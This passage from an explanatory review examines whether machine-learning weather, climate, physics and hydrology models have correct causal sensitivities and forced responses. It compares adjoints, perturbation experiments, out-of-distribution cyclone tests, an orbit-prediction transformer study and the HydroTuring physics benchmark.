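where Rᵢ(x) stands for the other features of record i after the intervention do(X = x). Loftus and colleagues call the resulting curve total dependence.

Their main example is a simulation in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Suppose income rises from 0.5 to 1. With funding fixed, the average salary falls by 0.75. If funding responds to income, funding rises by 1.75 and the average salary rises by 1. A model that had learned the second equation exactly would therefore have a falling partial dependence curve for income, but its total dependence curve would rise over this range.

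Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always shows a direct effect on the model's prediction, which is the effect of changing one feature while all the features downstream of it keep their original values. They also found a reversal in real data, using a neural network that predicts the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. Raising the level of the protein PKA lowered the prediction according to partial dependence, ALE and SHAP, but raised it according to total dependence.

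The graph matters even when the features are uncorrelated. Take the product x₁x₂ of two random signs again. If neither feature affects the other, switching x₁ reverses the output. Now suppose x₂ = x₁E, where E is another random sign. Switching x₁ then switches x₂ too, so the output stays the same. As Gao and Zhao point out, x₁ and x₂ are statistically independent in both cases, so one can't tell from the data which graph is right.

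A wrong causal graph gives misleading results here, as it does with causal Shapley values, so Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curve for several plausible graphs and showing the range. The user needs to know only how the chosen feature affects the features downstream of it, not the complete graph.

### The model's response and the world's

Even with the right graph, a causal dependence plot describes only the model. In the salary simulation, Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest. The plot correctly showed that, with funding held fixed, the forest's predicted salary rose with parental income. Under the same conditions, the true salary falls, so the forest had learned the wrong direct effect.

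Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically for a model's output, because the output is a known function of the inputs. For the real outcome, researchers have to justify that assumption with knowledge from outside the model.

Even a perfect sensitivity test of the barometer forecast would show only that the model's response to the needle is 1, not that the real wind's response is 0. Finding the true response requires an outside reference, such as an experiment, a physical law, or a physics-based model with an adjoint (a companion program that computes the sensitivity of one output to every input).

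## Do AI weather and fluid models have the sensitivities that physics predicts?

In weather and fluid dynamics, researchers know the governing equations, so they can calculate how a small change in the present should affect the future. Several groups have compared these calculated responses with those of trained neural networks. Some networks match the physics closely, while others forecast well but respond to changes in physically unrealistic ways.

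### What an adjoint computes

Let x₀ be the present state of the atmosphere, meaning the temperature, wind and humidity at every grid point. A forecast model M turns it into a later state, xₜ = M(x₀). Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, describe two tools for studying small changes to x₀. The first, the tangent-linear model, is the matrix L of the slopes of every output with respect to every input. It carries a small change forwards in time:

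δxₜ = L δx₀.

The second tool, the adjoint, is the transpose of L. It starts from a single forecast quantity J, such as the average wind over a bay, and carries the gradient of J backwards:

∂J/∂x₀ = Lᵀ ∂J/∂xₜ.

Measuring the sensitivities of a model with a million inputs by changing one input at a time would take a million runs, whereas the adjoint gives them all in one backward run.

Suppose the wind blows from a western town to an eastern one, and let W and E be their departures from normal temperature. In each time step, W becomes 0.5W and E becomes 0.8W + 0.2E. Let J be the value of E after two steps. The sensitivities of J to W and E are 0 and 1 at the end, 0.8 and 0.2 one step earlier, and 0.56 and 0.04 at the start. The sensitivity moves upwind as we go back in time, and researchers look for the same pattern in weather models.

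Backpropagation gives the same kind of quantity for a neural network. In training, it applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to work out how to adjust the weights. Continuing to the inputs gives ∂J/∂x₀. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that neural forecasters are differentiable by construction, whereas adjoints of complex physics-based models take a lot of work to build and maintain. But backpropagation gives the network's sensitivities, which may differ from the atmosphere's.

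### Four networks and one convecting fluid

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison so far in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They use the term sensitivity fidelity for how well a model's sensitivities agree with a trusted reference or established physics. They simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below and cooled from above forms rising plumes and circulating cells. They then trained four emulators, data-driven models that reproduce the behaviour of a physical system or its simulation, on the same 50 simulations with the same error measure and training schedule. The reference adjoint came from the same equations as the training data, so differences in resolution, variables or physics could not explain a mismatch.

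On 20 new simulations, the average relative forecast error of every network stayed below about 0.12 for 100 steps. The researchers then took the average temperature in a target region at step 20 as J and computed its sensitivity to the temperature and velocity everywhere at earlier times. They compared each network's sensitivities ĝ with the adjoint's sensitivities g in two ways:

cosine similarity = ⟨ĝ, g⟩/(‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

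relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖/‖g‖

Here ⟨ĝ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of g's squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, whatever their overall size.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
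| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

The second-best forecaster did no better on sensitivity than the worst. A map of zeros would have a relative error of 1, so it would have been closer to the truth than the average map from three of the four networks. This is partly because some sensitivities were too large. But even with the best possible rescaling, a map with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would have a relative error of about 0.95.

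In one example, the adjoint's temperature sensitivity formed a continuous band along the side of a plume that later entered the target region. The best network reproduced this band, but the Swin Transformer produced scattered positive and negative patches, with exaggerated values near the target and little sensitivity along much of the plume's path.

These faults also appeared with perturbations of realistic size. Chen and colleagues applied a set of perturbations to the simulation and to each network. The networks' responses were close to what their own gradients predicted, but often far from the simulation's response. The Swin Transformer did worst. Although its forecasts were accurate, it would give forecasters a poor estimate of how uncertainty about the starting state spreads.

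The experiment shows that a low forecast error is not enough to establish that a model's sensitivities are correct. It doesn't show that forecast accuracy and correct sensitivities are unrelated in general, because it covers only one idealised, two-dimensional flow, and the best forecaster also had the best sensitivities.

### Why training on states leaves sensitivities open

Training penalises errors in the predicted state but not in the model's slopes, so a model can predict the state accurately and still have large errors in its slopes. For example, if the true relation is y = x, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is 1.

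The training data may also lack the changes that an adjoint describes. Temperature and velocity vary together in a flowing fluid, so rules with different slopes can fit the data equally well, as with the error-free barometer.

Architecture and training also influence the sensitivities a network learns. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks that discard fine-scale waves may lose local pathways, and that the Swin Transformer may break up its sensitivities by dividing the image into windows. They present these as hypotheses because they did not vary one design choice at a time. Penalising errors in the sensitivities during training might help, but this requires reliable reference sensitivities or a substitute.

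### The El Niño test

Most practical forecasting problems have no matched adjoint, so Chen and colleagues tried indirect checks on CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. From 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data, CTEFNet predicts the temperature of a central Pacific region over the next 24 months, with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. They averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

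The sensitivities passed three checks. First, they were statistically consistent across events and kept their main features when the researchers left out any of the three strongest events. Second, they correctly predicted how the network's output would respond to realistically sized changes in sea temperature and wind. Third, they agreed with known physics. From about nine months ahead, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds both raised the predicted temperature. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water spread east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the predicted temperature, consistent with a known remote influence.

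The first two checks test only the network, so a consistently wrong model, such as the barometer forecast Ŷ = P, can pass them. The convection experiment is direct evidence of this weakness, because the networks with poor sensitivities also predicted their own responses well.

The agreement with known physics is more informative, but a network that had only learned which patterns usually precede El Niño could also show it. Chen and colleagues call the agreement consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation.

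### Cyclone Xynthia

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. They used SFNO, a network trained on past weather, to compute how the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They could compare the result with an earlier study that had done the same calculation with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

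The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that the storm's winds depended strongly on a narrow filament of moisture stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The network also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to the north–south wind, though its maps were coarser and their peaks generally lower. Changing the starting state in the direction of the sensitivities strengthened the predicted winds, and the opposite change mostly weakened them.

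The one clear discrepancy was that the network's forecast also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical principle that would link these conditions to the winds near the surface, and they suggest that the network may have learned a spurious correlation.

The paper calls its comparison purely qualitative because the two models used different starting data, grids and variables. For example, it compared sensitivity to relative humidity in one model with sensitivity to specific humidity in the other. A comparison by eye can miss large errors. In the convection experiment, FNO also recovered part of the correct temperature band, but its average cosine similarity was only about 0.3.

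Xynthia was also in the network's training data. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples and the network wasn't trained specifically for 36-hour forecasts. Memorising the storm's path would not by itself produce the right sensitivities. The larger limitation is that one storm can't show how often the network gets its sensitivities right.

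### A disturbance that stays where it started

Tian and colleagues reached a much less favourable verdict on GraphCast, a purely data-driven weather model, and a mixed one on NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. They asked whether forecasters could use these models in data assimilation, which adjusts a model's starting state to fit observations. One common form uses the adjoint to determine which parts of the state to adjust, so wrong sensitivities can put corrections in the wrong place.

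Researchers changed the west–east wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In the physics-based model MPAS-A, the disturbance travelled downstream. In GraphCast, part of it did too, but a strong disturbance remained where it had started. The same fault appeared when they calculated backward from the temperature at a chosen point. That temperature should have depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, but in GraphCast it depended only on the earlier temperature at the same point. NeuralGCM did show upstream patterns, but with noise at various heights.

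A programming error is unlikely to explain these results. For any change δx₀ and any set of output weights λ, a correct adjoint must satisfy

⟨L δx₀, λ⟩ = ⟨δx₀, Lᵀλ⟩,

and the two sides agreed to 15 digits. The physics-based reference is imperfect, though. Its adjoint leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, which might explain some of the differences, particularly in humidity. It is harder to see how this omission could make a disturbance in the jet stream stay in place.

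The design of such models offers a possible explanation. Beucler and colleagues note that many AI weather models in effect predict the change in the state and add it to the current state:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ).

A disturbance at one point therefore stays there unless f cancels it. Real weather never differs from a training example at only one grid point, so training may do little to teach the network this cancellation.

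### The butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales and limit how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. To test whether AI models reproduce this, Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran six of them from starting states that differed by only 0.1% of the uncertainty in current weather analyses. These analyses estimate the atmosphere's state from observations and a forecast model.

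In ICON, a physics-based model with a 2.5 km grid, the variance of the wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start. If these models were right, forecasters could extend their forecasts indefinitely by reducing the initial error. Coarser versions of ICON instead gave a forecast limit of 12 to 13 days by the study's criterion.

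Other AI models, including GraphCast, showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was not tied to rainfall. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics processors to CPUs. Low-precision arithmetic probably introduced errors larger than the disturbances under study.

Selz and Craig attribute the problem mainly to the training data, because architecture and size made little difference. The analyses used for training contain errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. A model trained to minimise average error should therefore predict the average outcome over all the true states that a recorded state could represent.

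Such averaging flattens fine-scale responses. Suppose the true outcome is sin(kx), and the true x is normally distributed around its recorded value with standard deviation σ. The best prediction from the recorded value is then

exp(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx).

If kσ = 3, its slope is about 1/90 of the true slope. Even a perfectly trained model would then have the wrong sensitivity, and more records with the same errors would not correct it.

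This fault does little harm in everyday forecasting. After about 48 hours, the differences grew at similar rates in all the models, doubling roughly once a day. Today's forecasts start with errors already large enough to grow at this slower rate. Selz and Craig caution that the fast growth may still matter in rare weather patterns, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America.

Some newer models generate a set of possible forecasts from one starting state. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with a physics-based ensemble. In all four, the uncertainty spread to larger scales over time, as it should. At scales of about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with too little spread, which did not grow fast enough to make up the difference. The other three began with about as much spread as was possible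 at that scale, so the experiment reveals little about how they would respond to a tiny disturbance. These three also had realistic amounts of kinetic energy at each scale but did not transfer it from small scales to large ones as expected. All of these results come from forecasts started on a single date.

### Correcting one variable

Another test uses large changes instead of tiny ones. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, made 60-day forecasts with four AI weather models. After 30 days, when the forecasts no longer resembled the actual weather, they began replacing the temperature field with the true one every six hours, while letting the models predict the winds and pressures.

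Physics predicts these should improve too. Warm air takes up more space than cold air, so temperature affects the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. Differences in that height drive the wind. The table shows how much the errors in height and west–east wind fell in the middle of the atmosphere, compared with a run without corrections. Negative numbers mean the errors grew.

| Model | Reduction in height error, range over four latitudes | Reduction in wind error near the equator (2° N) |
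|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% |

GraphCast did better away from the tropics when the researchers corrected the winds instead. Its temperature error then fell by 69% at 40° N but rose by 41% at 2° N. In the temperature experiment, when the researchers corrected all 37 levels of the atmosphere, the model eventually produced winds of about 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented this.

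Diggikar and colleagues ran each experiment only once per model, always from the same starting date, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Sixty days is also far beyond the range of an ordinary weather forecast, and a model may respond differently when its state is still realistic.

Even a large improvement doesn't show that a model has learned the direction of cause and effect. Correcting a wrong needle reading would improve the forecast Ŷ = P, although the needle does not drive the wind. The experiment tests whether a model has learned which temperatures and winds occur together. That is useful for data assimilation, but a model could learn this and still respond incorrectly when something changes the temperature alone.

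### Why the verdicts differ

Networks of the same design can pass one test and fail another. SFNO, the network used in the Xynthia study and the basis of FourCastNet V2, gave realistic sensitivities for the storm but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Correcting its temperatures also barely improved its winds near the equator.

Much of this depends on scale. Xynthia's sensitivities involved weather patterns hundreds or thousands of kilometres long, large enough for the training data to show how they develop. The initial disturbances in the butterfly experiments were far smaller than the errors in those data.

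The results also depend on lead time. Six hours is a single step for GraphCast, so a disturbance that wrongly stays in place is easy to see. Over 36 hours, the growth of large weather systems has more influence on the result. Beyond a few days, the physics-based adjoint becomes unreliable because it relies on disturbances staying small enough to grow linearly. Baño-Medina and colleagues hope to use AI sensitivities more than five days ahead, but researchers can no longer use an adjoint to check them at that range.

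A good result for one AI weather model is weak evidence about another, because the models can respond differently to the same change. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, found evidence that AI weather models represent the atmosphere in similar ways despite their different designs. Yet correcting the temperature near the equator improved the winds in Aurora and made them worse in GraphCast.

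Which test matters depends on how the sensitivities will be used. The Xynthia result is encouraging for forecasters deciding where to take extra measurements before a storm, who need the sensitivities to be right for large weather systems over a day or two. But Pangu-Weather would give a badly misleading answer to a scientist estimating how much further ahead forecasts could reach with better measurements, because that estimate depends on getting the growth of tiny errors right.

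## Does a model that forecasts well respond correctly when conditions change?

Adjoints can check a weather model's sensitivities only a few days ahead, but climate scientists need to know how the climate responds over months or decades if the ocean warms or carbon dioxide rises. They call this the forced response. In several experiments, models that reproduced ordinary conditions well got forced responses wrong.

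### A small push, averaged over many runs

In a chaotic system, two runs that differ by a tiny push soon have little in common, so comparing one pair reveals little about the push's effect. Averages over many runs are much steadier, and linear response theory, from statistical physics, describes how a small push shifts them. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2026) proposes using this theory to test whether an emulator has learned the right causal relations.

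A researcher first runs the model for a long time and picks many states from that run as starting points. From each one, the researcher runs the model twice, once unchanged and once with variable xⱼ raised by a small amount Δ, such as 1% of its standard deviation. The response of variable xₖ after time t is

Rₖⱼ(t) = [⟨xₖ(t)⟩pushed − ⟨xₖ(t)⟩unchanged]/Δ,

where ⟨ ⟩ stands for the average over all the runs. The responses for every pair of variables make up the response operator. Researchers can measure the response of a variable's variance in the same way.

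In the adjoint example of two towns, each step changes the western temperature W to 0.5W and the eastern temperature E to 0.8W + 0.2E. Raising W by 1 raises E by 0.8 after one step, 0.56 after two and 0.312 after three. Raising E never changes W. The two temperatures would be correlated in weather records, but the response operator shows that the influence runs only from west to east. E responds to W after a single step, which indicates a direct effect; a response that first appears later must have passed through another variable.

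The response operator also predicts the effect of any small forcing. If fⱼ(t) is the push on variable j at time t, the average of xₖ shifts by

δ⟨xₖ(t)⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ.

The formula adds up what remains of the effects of all earlier pushes. Suppose something warms the western town by an extra 0.1 degrees at every step. After three steps, the eastern town is warmer by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.56 + 0.312), or about 0.17 degrees, rising eventually to 0.2 degrees. The formula also works for nonlinear systems if the pushes are small. An emulator with the right response operator will therefore respond correctly to every small forcing, so nobody has to test each one separately.

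We can't perturb the real atmosphere and rerun it thousands of times. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem lets us estimate the operator from an undisturbed record instead, but only if the record contains the variables that matter. Falasca points out that every causal inference method has this limitation.

### Seeing all of a system or only part of it

Falasca tested emulators on three equations with random noise, a system that imitates the mathematical structure of large-scale atmospheric flow. The training run had ten million time steps, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

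When a neural emulator was given all three variables, it reproduced how often each value occurs and how the averages respond to forcing applied to the first variable. It also captured the changes in variance fairly well. A linear emulator trained on the same data got the average responses roughly right but showed no change in variance, as theory predicts for linear models. The neural emulator also responded well to a different forcing that grew slowly over time.

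In a second version of the system, two of the variables changed much faster than the first, and the emulator was given only the slow one. Falasca argues that this is the only workable choice of single variable, because the combined effect of the fast variables on the slow one resembles random noise. When the emulator represented this effect as noise of constant strength, it got the distribution of values wrong and did not reproduce the change in variance. Letting the noise's strength depend on the slow variable gave a much better distribution and a roughly correct response in the variance.

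Even then, the responses faded too slowly. The slow variable affects the hidden ones, which later affect it in turn, so its future depends on its past as well as its present value. Averaging the training data over ten time steps removed much of this memory, and the emulator then closely matched both the distribution and the response of the variance.

Success with all three variables is a best case, because no climate emulator has unlimited data or includes every relevant process. The partial case shows that an emulator can reproduce a system's normal behaviour well and still respond incorrectly when that system is perturbed. Checking only averages can also hide errors, since both kinds of noise gave similar average responses.

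### Warming the ocean patch by patch

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), developed at the Allen Institute for AI, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. It can simulate decades this way, with sea-surface temperatures supplied from outside. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, studied ACE2-ERA5, a version trained on ERA5, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

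The balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere depends on where the ocean warms. Warming the subtropical eastern Pacific reduces the low clouds there, so the planet reflects less sunlight. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the air high above the eastern Pacific, which increases those low clouds, so the planet reflects more.

The researchers warmed and cooled 109 patches of ocean, one at a time, by up to 2 °C in 12-year simulations. The resulting map of sensitivities resembled the average map from five physics-based climate models and showed the expected contrast between the eastern and western Pacific, but its local effects were weaker.

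They then multiplied the sensitivity at each place by the historical change in sea temperature there and added up the results. As the planet warms, it should send more energy to space, but the total from ACE2-ERA5 showed no such trend. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how a realistic map can give a wrong total. Warming a patch increases the energy balance in some regions and reduces it in others, and these changes largely cancel. In the three patches examined most closely, the global change was only a few per cent of the largest regional changes, so modest regional errors can exceed it.

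An older version of ACE had the opposite problem. Its map was noisy and had the wrong sign in some regions, but its historical total was comparable to those of the physics-based models. Van Loon and colleagues suggest that its errors cancelled. Testing only the map or only the total would have missed a fault in one of the two emulators.

Nobody knows the true sensitivities, so it is hard to say how wrong ACE2-ERA5 was. Satellite measurements don't isolate them, because satellites measure the total energy imbalance, which also includes the direct effect of greenhouse gases. The method adds uncertainty too, since the historical total looked more realistic when Van Loon and colleagues used only warm patches of 4 °C. ERA5 also has the wrong long-term trend in the energy imbalance, so a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still get that trend wrong.

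Wu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training ACE2 on a simulation from a physics-based model, EAMv3, and then running the same patch experiments in both. The two sensitivity maps had a correlation of 0.53, with the largest differences in the northeastern tropical Pacific. This version of ACE2 reproduced the historical trend, but its reconstruction varied too little from year to year. They call this an important improvement but do not yet recommend ACE2 as a substitute for the physics-based model. They suspect that 51 years of simulated history contain too few ocean temperature patterns for ACE2 to learn the effect of each region.

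Falasca built a small emulator for this one problem. It represents the ocean by 20 large-scale temperature patterns and the radiation by a single global average. Falasca trained it on data from a 600-year climate simulation with constant carbon dioxide, then gave it the ocean temperatures from a simulation in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. The emulator predicted a trend in the radiation balance of −0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in the simulation after subtracting the direct effect of carbon dioxide. This is good evidence about the link from ocean temperature to radiation, but it does not test the whole climate response, because the emulator did not have to predict the ocean's warming. The paper does not report the response of the variance, because it changed when Falasca retrained part of the emulator.

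In the convection experiment, the gradients matched the networks' own outputs but often did not match the physics. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradients of cBottle, an emulator that generates atmospheric states from ocean temperatures, similarly matched its outputs. But radiation in cBottle was 10 to 100 times more sensitive to Pacific temperatures than in physics-based models.

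### Two causes that rise together

Some versions of ACE have both sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs. The two rise together in the training data, so an emulator can wrongly attribute some of one's effect to the other and still fit the data. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that when the ocean warmed uniformly but carbon dioxide didn't change, one version predicted that the land would cool. When carbon dioxide alone suddenly quadrupled, another version's atmosphere shifted almost immediately to the state it should have reached only after the ocean had slowly warmed.

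They broke the correlation by running nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model, warming the ocean by 1 °C a year while changing carbon dioxide to a new random level every 30 days. An emulator trained on these runs and some of the older data responded accurately in both situations, with about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier version. The new simulations are interventions on the physics-based model, so they supply the information that ordinary records lack, but the emulator inherits that model's errors.

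No such experiment is possible for emulators trained on observations. Carbon dioxide has risen so steadily that an emulator can infer the date from it and predict warmer air simply because the date is later. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, therefore excluded it as an input. When researchers raised the models' ocean temperatures by 2 °C or 4 °C, the models disagreed much more than they had for historical temperatures. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to a physics-based model, in which land warms more than ocean. ACE2.1-ERA5 and two others underestimated the warming even over the ocean.

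Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to correct ACE's weak warming trend by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step, so that the emulator could not rely too heavily on any one of them. For 2015–2024, which the training data did not cover, masking reduced the underestimate of the trend from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade.

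Emulators can do better when the new climate is closer to the old one. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), ocean emulators reproduced how the average and variability of a simulated climate changed when the Earth's orbit was set to that of several thousand years ago. This shifted the average climate only modestly, so it was an easier test than strong future warming.

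### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conditions can also go beyond anything on record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with the weather model FourCastNet. They removed every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to tropical cyclones of category 3 to 5. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, or on data with the same number of samples removed at random. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 category 5 storms, which they defined as those with pressures below 970 hPa.

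The versions whose training data included strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. Yet this version was about as accurate as the others for global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

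The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help the model. Such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical storms from other regions did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many category 5 storms in the affected region. It was usually less accurate than the model trained on all the data, but about as accurate for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms.

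This pattern suggests that FourCastNet learned something about how strong tropical cyclones develop that applies in more than one ocean, but that it could not learn this from weaker storms. Violations of physical laws don't explain the difference, because the version trained on all the data violated a basic balance between wind and pressure about as badly.

The way the researchers removed the storms may have made the failure worse. They also had to remove the 12 hours before the pressure fell below 988 hPa, so every storm in the remaining data that approached this threshold stopped short of it, and the model could have learned that storms always do. Real records have a similar gap beyond the strongest storm ever observed, but it affects far fewer storms.

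The experiment covers one type of extreme weather and one model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it needed little enough computing to train 25 times. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but this remains to be tested. Including strong storms in the training data may not be enough to correct the weakness. Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026), in *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, saved a network repeatedly during training and found that, for some storms, it learned information about intensity and later lost it. The loss occurred in unusually moist surroundings, and they suggest the network may have unlearned the relation between moisture and intensity.

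### From orbits to forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately long before Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the physics behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

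They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new task of predicting the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. When a simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the same search recovered the right law every time.

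Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that did not depend on forces. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different target calculated from the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network had organised orbits by these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states, but its predictions for such orbits often differed.

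One objection is that orbits reveal very little about a planet's mass. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, the planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its path, but the force on the planet is still proportional to that mass. The network therefore lacked information that the comparison method received directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by supplying two known forces from each test system.

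Two of their other results are harder to dismiss this way. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so the planet's mass no longer mattered, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal their masses. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

The five strange formulas don't show that the network used five different laws of gravity. The search program always returns some formula, even if the predictions are inaccurate and follow no law. The successful comparison shows only that the search works when the predictions are good.

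The probe also examines the network after further training, so a failure could come partly from the fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to know how a model adapts to new tasks rather than what its internal values encode. Their results are good evidence that learning to predict orbits did not give the network a description of the planets that it could easily reuse. But they are not evidence that the original network would respond wrongly to a change in a planet's speed, because Kepler's rules are enough to predict the new orbit without any notion of force. To test that response, a researcher would have to change the speed in the input and compare the predicted path with the true one.

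Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network might learn so little beyond its task. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some of the rest. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better when fine-tuned on three new tasks about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

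## How is physical knowledge turned into a test that a model can fail?

A physical law can reveal an error in a model even where there are no observations to check the model against. For example, rain that falls on a river's catchment must always run off, evaporate or stay in storage. In *HydroTuring*, a benchmark of physics tests for hydrological models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show why the usual accuracy scores can't replace such a check. They fitted two simple models to the same daily record of river flow. One conserves water exactly, while the other sends 15% of its incoming water to a sink that does not appear in its outputs.

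Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Qₜ − Q̂ₜ)²/Σ(Qₜ − Q̄)²,

where Qₜ is the observed flow on day t, Q̂ₜ is the model's flow and Q̄ is the average observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average every day scores 0. The conserving model scored 0.97 and the leaking one 0.93. A widely used guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

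The leak can go unnoticed because river flow is only one way water leaves a catchment. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year and 400 mm reaches the river. A model that conserves water has to count the other 600 mm as evaporation. A model that leaks can lose 150 mm and count only 450 mm as evaporation, so its river flow is still correct but the evaporation figure it gives an irrigation planner is too low.

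Long records don't solve this problem. Six quantities such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, each divided into ten levels, can combine in a million ways. Forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of these combinations.

### Building a test

HydroTuring contains 37 tests: 24 for the conservation of mass, 7 for energy and 6 for momentum. Each test starts from a law. For water, the law is

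P + G − E − Q − A = ΔS,

where P is precipitation, G is any exchange of water with the outside that the model reports, E is evaporation, Q is runoff and A is what people withdraw. ΔS is the change in the water stored in soil, snow, plants, aquifers and channels.

The simplest test runs a model on ten years of artificial weather and adds up the water that this equation cannot account for. The model fails if the total exceeds 5% of precipitation. The program generates the weather when the test runs, so a developer can't train a model on the test cases.

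A model that ignores one of its inputs could still pass a test that uses a single run, so 18 of the tests compare two or more runs. In the warming test, for instance, the second run has the same rain as the control run, but the air is 3 °C warmer and evaporative demand is higher to match. To pass, the model must predict less runoff than in the control run.

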